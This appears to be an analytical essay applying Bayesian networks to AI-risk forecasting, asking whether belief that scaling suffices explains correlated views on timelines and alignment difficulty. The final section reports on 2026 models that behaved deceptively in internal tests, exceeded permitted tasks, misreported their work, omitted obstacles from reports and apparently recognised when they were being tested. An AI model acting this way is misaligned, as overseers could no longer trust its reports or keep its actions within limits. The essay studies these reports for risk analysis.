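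Field's network of the most strongly correlated beliefs is weak evidence against S as the main link. It includes five of the statements and the respondents' preferred speed for building AGI, but not the statement about existing methods. If opinions about scaling explained the clusters, that statement should be near the middle of the network. The network doesn't show whether expected timelines and risk are correlated, because its timeline variable records how soon respondents want AGI, not how soon they expect it.

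The survey also asked about familiarity with ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. Respondents who were more familiar with this idea tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature, but people who are already worried have more reason to read it, which would produce the same correlation. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read, so existing worries could not affect who read which passage. Three were warnings about future technology and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and a few minutes of reading is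 a poor test of how years in a field affect someone's views.

### Forecasters who agree about progress but not about risk

Forecasting tournaments provide a better test, because participants forecast particular AI developments as well as risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with an outstanding forecasting record, put it at 2.13%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The groups were much closer on short-term questions. For example, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035.

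The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI risk for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median sceptic began with a 0.10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and ended with 0.12%, while the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. Those responses can change the probability of catastrophe (C) without any change in S, T or D.

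The organisers wanted to know whether different expectations about AI up to 2030 explained the disagreement. If they did, the two groups should agree about risk once both suppose that a given development has happened. The development would then screen off a forecaster's camp from her risk estimate. Participants gave the probability of each development and the risk of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the risk if it didn't. Each cell below gives the median for the concerned group, then for the sceptics.

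| Development | Probability | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A milestone in AI coding by 2030 | 65% / 70% | 25% / 0.12% | 16% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems by 2030 | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 24% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find by 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.10% |
| Economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% | 20% / 0.10% |

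The groups nearly agreed about coding, but their risk estimates given the milestone still differed by a factor of about 200. Views about near-term coding therefore can't be the only shared cause of their opinions about progress and risk. The question about dangerous capabilities was one of the best participants found for bringing the groups together, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

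Growth above 15% is the closest of these developments to transformative AI. When the forecasters suppose that it happens, the gap between the two groups stays as large as before in percentage points. In odds, however, the concerned group's estimate goes from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 70 times, a reduction of roughly a quarter on a logarithmic scale. The sceptics thus treat transformative growth as a sign of danger, but most of the disagreement remains. Some concerned participants had a reason to lower their estimates, since a world that has had a year of such growth has evidently survived powerful AI at least that long.

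Opinions about S may still matter, because nobody asked the forecasters whether present methods suffice. The groups also agreed less about progress than the coding forecast suggests. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The difference of four centuries could explain much of the gap between the groups' estimates of risk by 2100.

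The cut-off at 2100 also creates a correlation by definition. Suppose two people both think that superintelligent AI would have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives, whenever that is. One gives a 90% chance of arrival before 2100 and the other gives 10%. Their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 are 22.5% and 2.5%, though they agree on how dangerous the technology is. When the survey extended the period to a thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as AI halving the human population, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The wider list of outcomes accounts for some of that convergence, so not all of it is evidence that the groups disagreed mainly about timing.

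The organisers had also chosen the participants for their views on risk. In the base diagram, risk lies downstream of T and D, so choosing them this way again selects on a collider. A person who expects powerful AI but gives a tiny risk must have some other reason for optimism, and a group of sceptics will contain many such people. The study is good evidence that people can agree about progress and still disagree hugely about risk, but it can't show how common this is among forecasters in general.

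The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests causes within the forecasters themselves. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The sceptics also spent more time on each question and met more of their deadlines, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. Any of these differences could affect estimates of both timelines and risk. The institute leaves the question of personality to further research because it had only 22 participants and no personality tests.

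### A direct test

A survey could distinguish the explanations by measuring how strongly timelines correlate with views on alignment difficulty, first across all respondents and then among those who share a view on S. In a hypothetical survey, 100 people think scaling suffices, and 80 of them expect transformative AI within ten years. Another 100 think it doesn't, and 20 of them expect transformative AI that soon. The table shows the share of people who think alignment is hard under two explanations of the same overall result.

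| | Expect AI within ten years | Expect it later |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 people | 56% | 44% |
| Scaling suffices, if S explains the link | 60% | 60% |
| Scaling doesn't suffice, if S explains the link | 40% | 40% |
| Either camp, if S plays no part | 56% | 44% |

If S fully explains the link, the 12-point difference disappears within each camp. If the difference only shrinks, S explains part of the link, and if it doesn't change, S explains none of it.

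Neither Field, Rosenberg and colleagues, nor the organisers of the 2026 survey report this second step. Field's questionnaire comes closest because it includes a statement about existing methods, but only 27% of respondents agreed with it, which is about 30 people if all 111 answered. In a group that size, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.36 to be distinguishable from zero. Researchers would need about 120 people who agree about S to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, the value in the 2026 survey. At Field's rate of agreement, they would have to survey about 450. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the data from its collaboration, but 22 people are too few, and S was not among the questions.

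A new survey would also need a separate question about D. The questions in all these surveys are about catastrophe or how serious the risks are, and the base diagram has an arrow from T to C. Even if S were the only shared cause of T and D, those who expected AI sooner among people who agreed about S would still have reason to give a higher risk, because there would be less time to prepare. The base diagram therefore allows timing and risk to stay correlated among these people, but a remaining correlation between timing and D would be evidence against S being the only source of the link.

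Even a clean result would explain only why people differ. If the opinions of Ana and her group about S happened to match the division between their teachers, the group would show no correlation within either camp, even though none of them connects T with D. To find out how one person's beliefs depend on each other, researchers would have to ask her for three figures: her credence in D, her credence in D if scaling suffices, and her credence in D if scaling suffices and timelines are short. If the last two are equal, S screens off T from D for her whenever S is true. Researchers could complete the check by asking the last two questions again for the case where scaling does not suffice. Forecasters in the 2023 collaboration answered conditional questions, so they can answer questions of this form, but those questions were about catastrophe and asked them to suppose only one development at a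 time.

### Shared training can pass on good arguments

A correlation between beliefs may be warranted even if its origin is social. Most people who accept continental drift also accept that vaccines prevent measles, largely because schools teach both. This is no reason to doubt either belief. AI safety courses might likewise teach sound reasons to expect short timelines and to think alignment is hard.

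The example also shows that this reply establishes little by itself. New evidence for continental drift is no reason to become more confident in vaccines, even though both beliefs are well founded and people who hold one tend to hold the other. For one person's estimates to move together, she must have learned something in her training that connects the claims, such as the argument that scaling would produce powerful systems soon and would do so through a kind of search that developers don't understand. She can then defend the connection with that argument, even though she first heard it from a friend.

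People can state at least part of their disagreement as arguments. In the 2023 collaboration, each group could summarise the other's case well, although a few participants complained of misunderstandings. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates over AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, analyses the opposing positions in terms of their different definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A list of premises doesn't show whether people hold an opinion because of them or found them afterwards to defend it, but it lets critics examine the premises as well as whom people associate with.

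The collaboration also found that people care a great deal about what their own side thinks. The concerned group's most informative question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 6% if they did and 32% if they did not. The sceptics would not change their estimates either way. Their most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would by 2030 put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median sceptic would put the risk at 1% if so and 0.02% if not. Participants may simply be deferring to their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would infer that surprising new information had persuaded people whose reasoning they trust. In that case, a participant who had already seen the information should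 react much less to her peers' change of mind, whereas someone who merely defers would react as before.

Shared training among experts reduces how much a survey of them should persuade an outsider. Suppose one expert's agreement multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.5. Ten experts who formed their opinions independently would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total. If all ten had accepted the same argument from the same teacher, their agreement would multiply the odds by little more than 1.5. An outsider who has examined the argument herself learns even less from how many people believe it.

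A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was harsher. He wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so one that fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is probably not good enough to be an exception. He also thought that AI safety researchers had more to gain from being right, because it would make their work some of the most important in history. Another commenter had offered an explanation that doesn't involve bias, which is that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to rely on theory because the historical record supports the other side. The superforecasters' records come mostly from questions that resolve within two years, so those records are limited evidence about which group judges the rest of the century better.

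## The view that the shared cause is too poorly defined to fix

A survey that sorts people by their opinion of "scaling suffices" (S) assumes that they all understand the phrase the same way. A critic can doubt that even one person attaches a definite meaning to it. On this view, S is vague and unobservable, so a diagram with S at the top turns a loose impression into figures such as 0.2355. If so, nobody can be certain of S in a sense precise enough for it to screen off anything.

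### Which methods count

One published example of this vagueness is *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), a list of published arguments for that conclusion by the research group AI Impacts. The group uses "current methods" to mean known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", but admits that it has "not precisely defined" the term. The meaning of "current" also changes over time. A technique invented in 2023 would have been a new idea when the list was compiled, but it is a current method now. A forecaster could therefore become more confident in S over the years only because the phrase has come to cover more techniques.

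She can fix part of this by naming a date. Decision analysts test a definition by asking whether a clairvoyant who sees the whole future could tell if it was met without first asking what it means. "Scaling suffices" fails that test, but "The first transformative AI will be a larger neural network trained with methods published before the end of 2026" comes much closer to passing.

The new wording also changes the claim. S is now about what present methods could achieve, whether or not anyone uses them to get there. If a new paradigm reaches transformative AI first, S might still be true, and the clairvoyant, who sees only what actually happens, might not be able to tell. The arrow from S to short timelines (T) depends on what present methods could do, but the arrow from S to hard alignment (D) depends on which kind of AI people build, since that is what they will have to align. News that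 a rival method is overtaking deep learning could therefore change the estimate for D without making it any less probable that present methods could reach transformative AI. Someone who expects such a race needs separate variables for what present methods could achieve and which kind of AI gets built, which the base diagram combines in S.

The fact that nobody can observe S is a smaller problem. The manager of the theatre troupe never tests the food either, and she still learns about it from the leading lady's illness. But she knows from experience how often bad food makes people ill. Nobody has a record of earlier cases in which scaling did or did not suffice, so any estimate of the probability of a benchmark result given S has to rest on judgement.

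### When two options are too few

A precise definition of S may still combine possibilities that the reader should keep separate. Suppose the reader of the mathematics result thinks three possibilities are equally likely: larger models alone are enough for transformative AI, deep learning needs additions such as a separate long-term memory, or transformative AI needs a new paradigm. She thinks H, the claim that some AI failure will frighten the public before transformative AI arrives, is most likely if deep learning needs additions, because she expects weak systems with memory and tools to cause trouble early. She thinks H is least likely under a new paradigm, which she expects to arrive with little notice.

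She then reads that several laboratories spent a year adding memory to their models and gained nothing. The table shows how this changes her credences.

| | Larger models alone | Deep learning with additions | New paradigm | H overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of H if this option is true | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Credence before the news | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Credence after the news | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

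The news supports the first option, which is S as the base diagram defines it. Learning S would raise the probability of H from 0.53 to 0.60. But the news lowers the probability of H from 0.53 to 0.43, because it counts most heavily against the option under which H is most probable.

A reader who considered only S and not-S would have changed her probability for H in the wrong direction. She would have given H a probability of 0.5 if S is false, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. She would then have used the product rule to raise the probability of H by (0.6 − 0.5) × (0.50 − 0.33), or about 0.017, to 0.55. This doesn't contradict Shogenji's theorem about chains of support, because the two-valued S doesn't screen off the news from H. Even for someone certain that larger models alone won't suffice, the news lowers the probability of H from 0.50 to 0.26, because it makes a new paradigm four times as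 probable as additions.

The result also depends on how broadly she defines "scaling suffices". If it includes deep learning with additions, her credence in it starts at 0.67 and the same news lowers it to 0.60. Two people who agree on every figure in the table could report credences of 0.33 and 0.67 in what they both call S, and then disagree about whether the news made S more or less likely. With the broader definition, the product rule does lower H, but only to 0.49, less than half the correct reduction.

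Supporters of the diagram can reply that S should simply have three values. The product rule then becomes a sum over the options:

P(H | E) − P(H) = Σ P(H | option) × [P(option | E) − P(option)].

Here that is 0.6 × 0.167 − 0.9 × 0.233 + 0.1 × 0.067, or about −0.10, which is correct. The base diagram would need 15 numbers instead of 11.

The critic may point out that "additions" covers many different things, but the forecaster doesn't have to keep splitting it forever. She needs to separate two options only if the news changes the ratio between their probabilities and the probability of H depends on which is true. She has to check this for each estimate, because a division that is fine enough for timelines may be too coarse for alignment.

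### When S is known only roughly

In practice, nobody is certain of S. Suppose the reader is 90% certain that scaling suffices and otherwise keeps the numbers from the first version of the worked example. If she learns that timelines are short, her credence in S rises to 0.97 and her credence in D falls from 0.42 to 0.405. When she gave S a probability of one half, the same news lowered her credence in D from 0.50 to 0.44. Being 90% sure of S therefore removes about three quarters of the effect.

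It removes less of the effect of surprising news. If she learns that timelines are long, her credence in S falls to 0.69 and her credence in D rises from 0.42 to 0.46. Her estimates of D for short and long timelines now differ by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 12 when S was an even bet, so almost half of the link remains. Someone who says she has mostly made up her mind about scaling should still revise her view of alignment if transformative AI doesn't arrive when she expected.

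Statisticians meet the same problem when they control for a variable they have measured badly. The psychologists Jacob Westfall and Tal Yarkoni illustrated it in 2016 with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which rise together because both depend on the heat. The correlation disappears if researchers control for the temperature, but some of it remains if they control only for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, and ice cream then seems to be connected with drowning in some other way. Collecting more data makes this mistake more likely, because a large sample lets researchers detect even a small leftover correlation. In some of Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, almost every large study produced the false conclusion.

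A survey about S could go wrong in the same way. In the hypothetical survey of 200 people, S explains the entire link between timelines and alignment difficulty. Suppose a fifth of each camp misunderstand the question about S and give the other camp's answer. Among the 100 people who now say that scaling suffices, 59% of those who expect transformative AI within ten years think alignment is hard, compared with 50% of the rest. The gap is nearly 9 points within each group of answers, compared with 12 points in the whole sample. A researcher would conclude that S explains only about a quarter of the link, and might look for a second shared cause that doesn't exist.

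Researchers can reduce this error by asking about S in several ways and using a statistical model that allows for mistakes in the answers, as Westfall and Yarkoni recommended. This requires a larger sample than the simpler test, and the surveys so far were too small even for that test.

### When the facts could not have been otherwise

A different objection is that S and D have clear meanings but can't be correlated. How hard it is to align a given kind of AI may be a fixed fact, like the melting point of iron or the truth of a theorem. If alignment is hard, perhaps it could never have been easy. In that case D never varies, so it can't be correlated with anything. The same may be true of S.

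This may be correct about the world, and Reichenbach's principle about common causes may not apply to D. But the product rule uses credences, and people can be unsure about fixed facts. For example, mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven claim that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Each time a computer search finds no counterexample, they can reasonably become a little more confident in the hypothesis and therefore in all of those results. If somebody proves the hypothesis, later searches will give no further support to any of them. The hypothesis and its consequences are necessary truths if they are true at all, but credences in them still change as they would with an ordinary shared cause.

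The objection is harder to answer when applied to conditional probabilities. If scaling necessarily suffices, then P(D | not-S) seems to be about an impossible world. The reader can avoid this problem by treating P(D | not-S) as the credence she would have that alignment is hard if she discovered that scaling does not suffice. Similarly, someone who can't remember whether 1,001 is prime might say that, if it is, nobody will find a factor other than 1 and 1,001. Her statement is reasonable given what she knows, even though 1,001 equals 7 × 11 × 13 and could not have been prime.

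Part of the objection still holds. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it describes someone who already knows all the theorems. To the extent that D is a matter of logic, the reader is using the theory's rules as an approximation. Logic is probably a small part of D, which depends largely on how training works in practice, and the rules do cover uncertainty about that.

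If S and D are fixed, nobody can change them, so it makes no sense to ask what would happen if somebody made scaling suffice. But the practical question about delay is about intervening on T, when transformative AI arrives, which people can change.

### Ranges in place of single figures

The complaint about false precision is justified if someone takes the last digits of 0.2355 seriously. The reader cannot know that P(D | S) is 0.40 rather than 0.35, but she can try a range of values and see which conclusions hold throughout.

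If P(D | S) could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the effect of the mathematics result on her credence in catastrophe (C) ranges from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.2. The effect changes direction when P(D | S) is about 0.37, and nobody can tell 0.37 from 0.40 by introspection. If P(T | S) is anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, the result raises her credence in T by 12.5 to 17.5 points. She can therefore be confident that the result shortens her timelines, but she can say only that its effect on her credence in catastrophe is small. If she had reasoned without numbers, she could easily have felt as sure about the direction of the change for catastrophe as for timelines.

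### What sits at the top of published models

Researchers who build larger models of AI risk have to decide whether timing, alignment difficulty and catastrophe share a parent. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project comes closest to the base diagram. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a map of the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk. The project's members extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, drawing on a literature review and talks with experts.

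The map is about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do. Daniel_Eth (2021), in *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*, describes three ways of estimating when it will arrive, one of which models particular routes to it, such as current deep learning. The route also determines the type of system that results, and *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* uses this type to estimate the chance that training will produce a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. The route therefore affects both timing and part of D, as S does in the base diagram.

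MTAIR distinguishes several routes. Deep learning and simulated evolution both involve training that can produce this failure, while copying a human brain into software does not. *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* suggests that simulated evolution might be more prone to the failure than machine learning, and machine learning more prone than hybrids that also use symbolic methods. Finding out that deep learning will suffice is then bad news about alignment for someone who expected brain copies or hybrids, but good news for someone who expected simulated evolution. Two values for S are therefore too few, because they would put all three alternatives into not-S. The MTAIR model also includes a second shared parent, the difficulty of making an AI slightly more intelligent, which influences both the route and the speed of takeoff.

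*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* comes from the same project but has no shared parent. It presents an interactive version of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, whose estimate of 5% by 2070 met with the objection about short timelines. The model multiplies six probabilities:

1. People can build AI systems with advanced planning abilities by the chosen date.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
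3. Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than superficially useful ones that do.
4. Developers deploy power-seeking systems that do great damage.
5. The systems take over.
6. The takeover destroys or severely limits humanity's potential.

The first step is close to T and the third to D.

Multiplying is correct as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, because conditional figures already include the effect of any shared cause. Errors arise when the user changes one probability and leaves the others as they were. In the first version of the worked example, short timelines have a probability of 0.50, and hard alignment has a probability of 0.44 given short timelines, so both occur together with probability 0.22. After the mathematics result, the first figure should rise to 0.65 and the second should fall to 0.415, which gives 0.27. A user who moved only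 the timelines slider would get 0.286, and the model has no prompt to change the second figure.

The model also lets users replace each figure with a spread of values that reflects how much Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed. It treats the six spreads as independent, although *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* concedes that the covariances between them "are likely not really zero". For two uncertain figures x and y, the average of the product is

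E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

and with six figures the missing terms can be very large. Suppose one reviewer gives every step a probability of 0.9 and another gives every step 0.3. Their final estimates are 53% and 0.07%, with an average of 27%. If the model averaged the two reviewers at each step and then multiplied, it would give less than 5%. Real reviewers are not so uniform, but any shared outlook that makes a person pessimistic about several steps at once has an effect in this direction.

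An online entry for a prize on forecasting AI risk criticises this kind of multiplication and uses a Bayesian network whose shared parent is the existence of a workable design for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The parent has arrows to whether anyone builds AGI, whether the AGI has misaligned goals, whether it can evade human control and whether it has enough power to cause a catastrophe. But the parent only determines whether there can be an AGI at all. If a design exists, the probability of misaligned goals is 0.6 or 0.8, depending on how well people understand the setting in which they deploy the AGI. The network doesn't distinguish between kinds of design, so it can't represent some kinds being easier to align than others.

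Unlike the other views, this network includes an effect of danger on timing, because people who can see that an AGI would have misaligned goals have less incentive to build it. On the network's central figures for 2070, the probability of misaligned goals is 0.44. Learning that somebody has built AGI raises it to 0.65, because AGI requires a workable design. Once the shared cause is known, the link between AGI being built and misaligned goals remains but becomes negative. For someone who already knew that a design and affordable hardware existed, the same news lowers the probability from 0.68 to 0.65, because people would have been less willing to build a system they knew to be misaligned.

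In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) conditioned their estimates on an AI system's publicly available scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill. They built nine networks, each for one type of cyberattack, and estimated the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the probability of success and the damage a successful attack does. A benchmark result is therefore a parent in these networks, whereas in the base diagram it is a child of S.

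Using a test score as the parent makes the parent observable, but the score is an imperfect measure of how useful an AI system is to criminals. Two systems with the same score may differ in ways that affect several of the four factors, so the factors can remain correlated after the score is fixed. The networks also cover only the economic damage from deliberate attacks. They don't include timelines or alignment difficulty, so they don't show whether those two have a common cause.

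### Where the numbers come from

Most of the probabilities in these models are personal judgements. MTAIR's members took the structure of their map from the literature, but users of their software supply the probabilities. *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* does describe a method for combining evidence about whether training will produce systems with goals of their own. The evidence comes from present-day machine learning, from firms within economies and from humans as products of natural selection. The method assumes that the answer screens off each piece of evidence from the others, meaning that they are independent once the answer is known. If a single intuition about optimisation lies behind all three, the method counts that intuition three times.

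In the model of Carlsmith's argument, users can choose Carlsmith's figures, his reviewers' or their own. The median of the reviewers' final estimates is 9.15%. Adding uncertainty to the six inputs to avoid false precision can mislead. If a user starts from Carlsmith's figures and widens the spread around each, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean, which is what matters for the probability of catastrophe, hardly changes. If the user instead assumes that humanity survives only by solving six problems, the same added uncertainty makes catastrophe look more probable.

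The prize entry uses some inputs from Carlsmith and other published forecasts, including a 65% chance that the necessary computing power will be affordable by 2070. Colours in its tables show which entries came from logic, which from earlier analyses and which were the author's own placeholders. All five starting probabilities have the same uncertainty for 2070, plus or minus 14.16 percentage points. The network gives a 1.68% risk of catastrophe by 2070, with an uncertainty of 1.25 points, and 6.53% by 2100. Because several inputs are placeholders, the second decimal place is meaningless, but the colours show other researchers which figures to improve first.

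Murray and colleagues had more data. They estimated the risk without AI from records of past attacks and threat intelligence, and an expert reviewed each of the nine baseline models. For the effect of AI, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for one type of attack, with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts so that they could produce estimates for every scenario. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but they often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. They were also less uncertain than the humans, especially about highly capable AI, where there is least evidence to justify confidence. The networks suggest that AI systems available at the time already increased the risk in seven of the nine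 scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but they hope that publishing them will help experts find exactly where they disagree.

Twenty-two experts discussed these difficulties at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). *Open Problems* notes that large Bayesian networks are hard to compute with and that experts find it difficult to supply well-calibrated probabilities. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but this is much harder for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. The paper covers only catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, and proposes no complete model even of these. It lists the structure of risk models and how to validate them among the open questions, so the field has no agreed test for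 whether a variable like S belongs at the top.

Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes software that uses language models to turn a text about AI risk into a causal diagram and then attach probabilities to it. He reports that it produced a network of Carlsmith's argument in minutes, where doing so by hand takes weeks, though he calls the extraction "imperfect" and its validation "preliminary". The software could make comparing the diagrams behind opposing views much less work. But if an author moves timelines and alignment difficulty together without saying why, the text contains no shared cause to extract, and a faithful network of it would leave S out.

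## Three AI developments of 2026 under the competing diagrams

To apply any of these diagrams to real news, a reader first has to decide which variables the news depends on. A benchmark score bears mainly on S, the claim that scaling suffices. A failed safety test bears on hard alignment (D). An incident during a test may result from a misaligned model or from a mistake by the people running the test. This section covers one development of each kind from 2026. The scores and dates are real, but the probabilities in the calculations are illustrative. The calculations start from the base example, in which the reader assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of S, D and short timelines (T) and thinks alignment is somewhat easier if scaling suffices.

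### A higher score on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a way to finish. People can solve all of the games, and an AI must solve them in few actions to score well. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by ddxgz, reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also stayed below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another in September.

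A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The second harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the second harness with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

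The same network scored both 62.7% and 99.9%, so the gain is not evidence that larger networks are enough. A fairer comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and the 7.8% that Sol scored on the Standard harness. The harness also affects how we should read the low scores from the spring. If poor memory held those models back, their failure was weaker evidence against S than it seemed.

In the earlier example, a striking result had a probability of 0.6 if scaling suffices and 0.2 if it doesn't. Suppose the reader decides that clever software could produce a high score even if scaling is about to stall, and raises the second figure to 0.4. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. Her credence in S goes to 0.60, and her credence in T rises by 6 percentage points, instead of 15, to 0.56. D falls to 0.48, and catastrophe (C) rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

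She could defend a higher ratio because ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even once it could finish the games. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. She could also defend a lower ratio, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply.

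People who stress the direct effect of time would agree about T but change their estimate of C more. If they see no connection between scaling and alignment difficulty, and so keep D at 0.5, the same 6-point rise in T raises C by 0.75 points.

On the view that other shared causes remain, the score could matter even to the friend who is certain of S, if it is evidence that AI advances in sudden jumps. ARC Prize describes Astra as a step change. But Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% came between the first results and Astra's, and some of the apparent jump may reflect how well each model works with the Standard harness. If the result is only 1.2 times as probable in a world where AI advances in jumps as in one where it doesn't, the friend's credence in D rises from 0.40 to 0.42.

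A critic who thinks S is poorly defined would ask whether memory software counts as scaling. Separating three possibilities shows how much the answer matters.

| | Larger models alone | Deep learning with additions | New paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scores if this is true | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Short timelines if this is true | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Credence before | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
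| Credence after | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Her credence in short timelines rises from 0.53 to 0.60. But if "scaling suffices" covers only the first column, her credence in it hasn't changed, and a product rule based on that definition would leave T unchanged. If the phrase covers the first two columns, her credence in it rises from 0.67 to 0.83.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done.

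These tests measured behaviour, so there is an arrow from D to the result, which is therefore evidence about D even for someone certain of S. If the result is twice as probable when alignment is hard as when it isn't, the reader's credence in D rises from 0.50 to 0.67. To find the effect on S, she compares the relative probability of the result if scaling suffices, 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, with its relative probability if scaling doesn't suffice, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Her credence in S falls to 1.4/3.0, or 0.47, and her credence in T falls from 0.50 to 0.48.

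For the friend who is certain of S, D rises from 0.40 to 0.57 and T stays at 0.80. The reader's credence in C rises from 0.233 to 0.285, about fifty times the increase after the ARC-AGI-3 score.

The ratio of 2 is debatable. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks. A model that gives up less easily may also be more likely to exceed its instructions. If so, the failure may reflect one training choice. OpenAI had also reported that when it gave models difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

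Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to the accompanying safety document, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A reader who takes this as a partial repair might lower her ratio from 2 to 1.5, which would put D at 0.60.

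She should be cautious about taking comfort from good test results, because the same document reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a good result has a probability of 0.9 if alignment isn't hard and 0.3 if it is. That result would then lower D from 0.50 to 0.25. Now suppose the model recognises half of all tests and always behaves well when it does. The two probabilities become 0.95 and 0.65, and the same result lowers D only to 0.41.

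For someone who stresses the direct effect of time, the shelving matters mainly because it changes how much extra time reduces risk. In the base example, bringing about long timelines instead of short ones reduced the risk of catastrophe by 12.5 points. With D at 0.67, the same delay reduces it by 15 points. The seven weeks between the two announcements are negligible compared with that delay, though OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable systems for a time.

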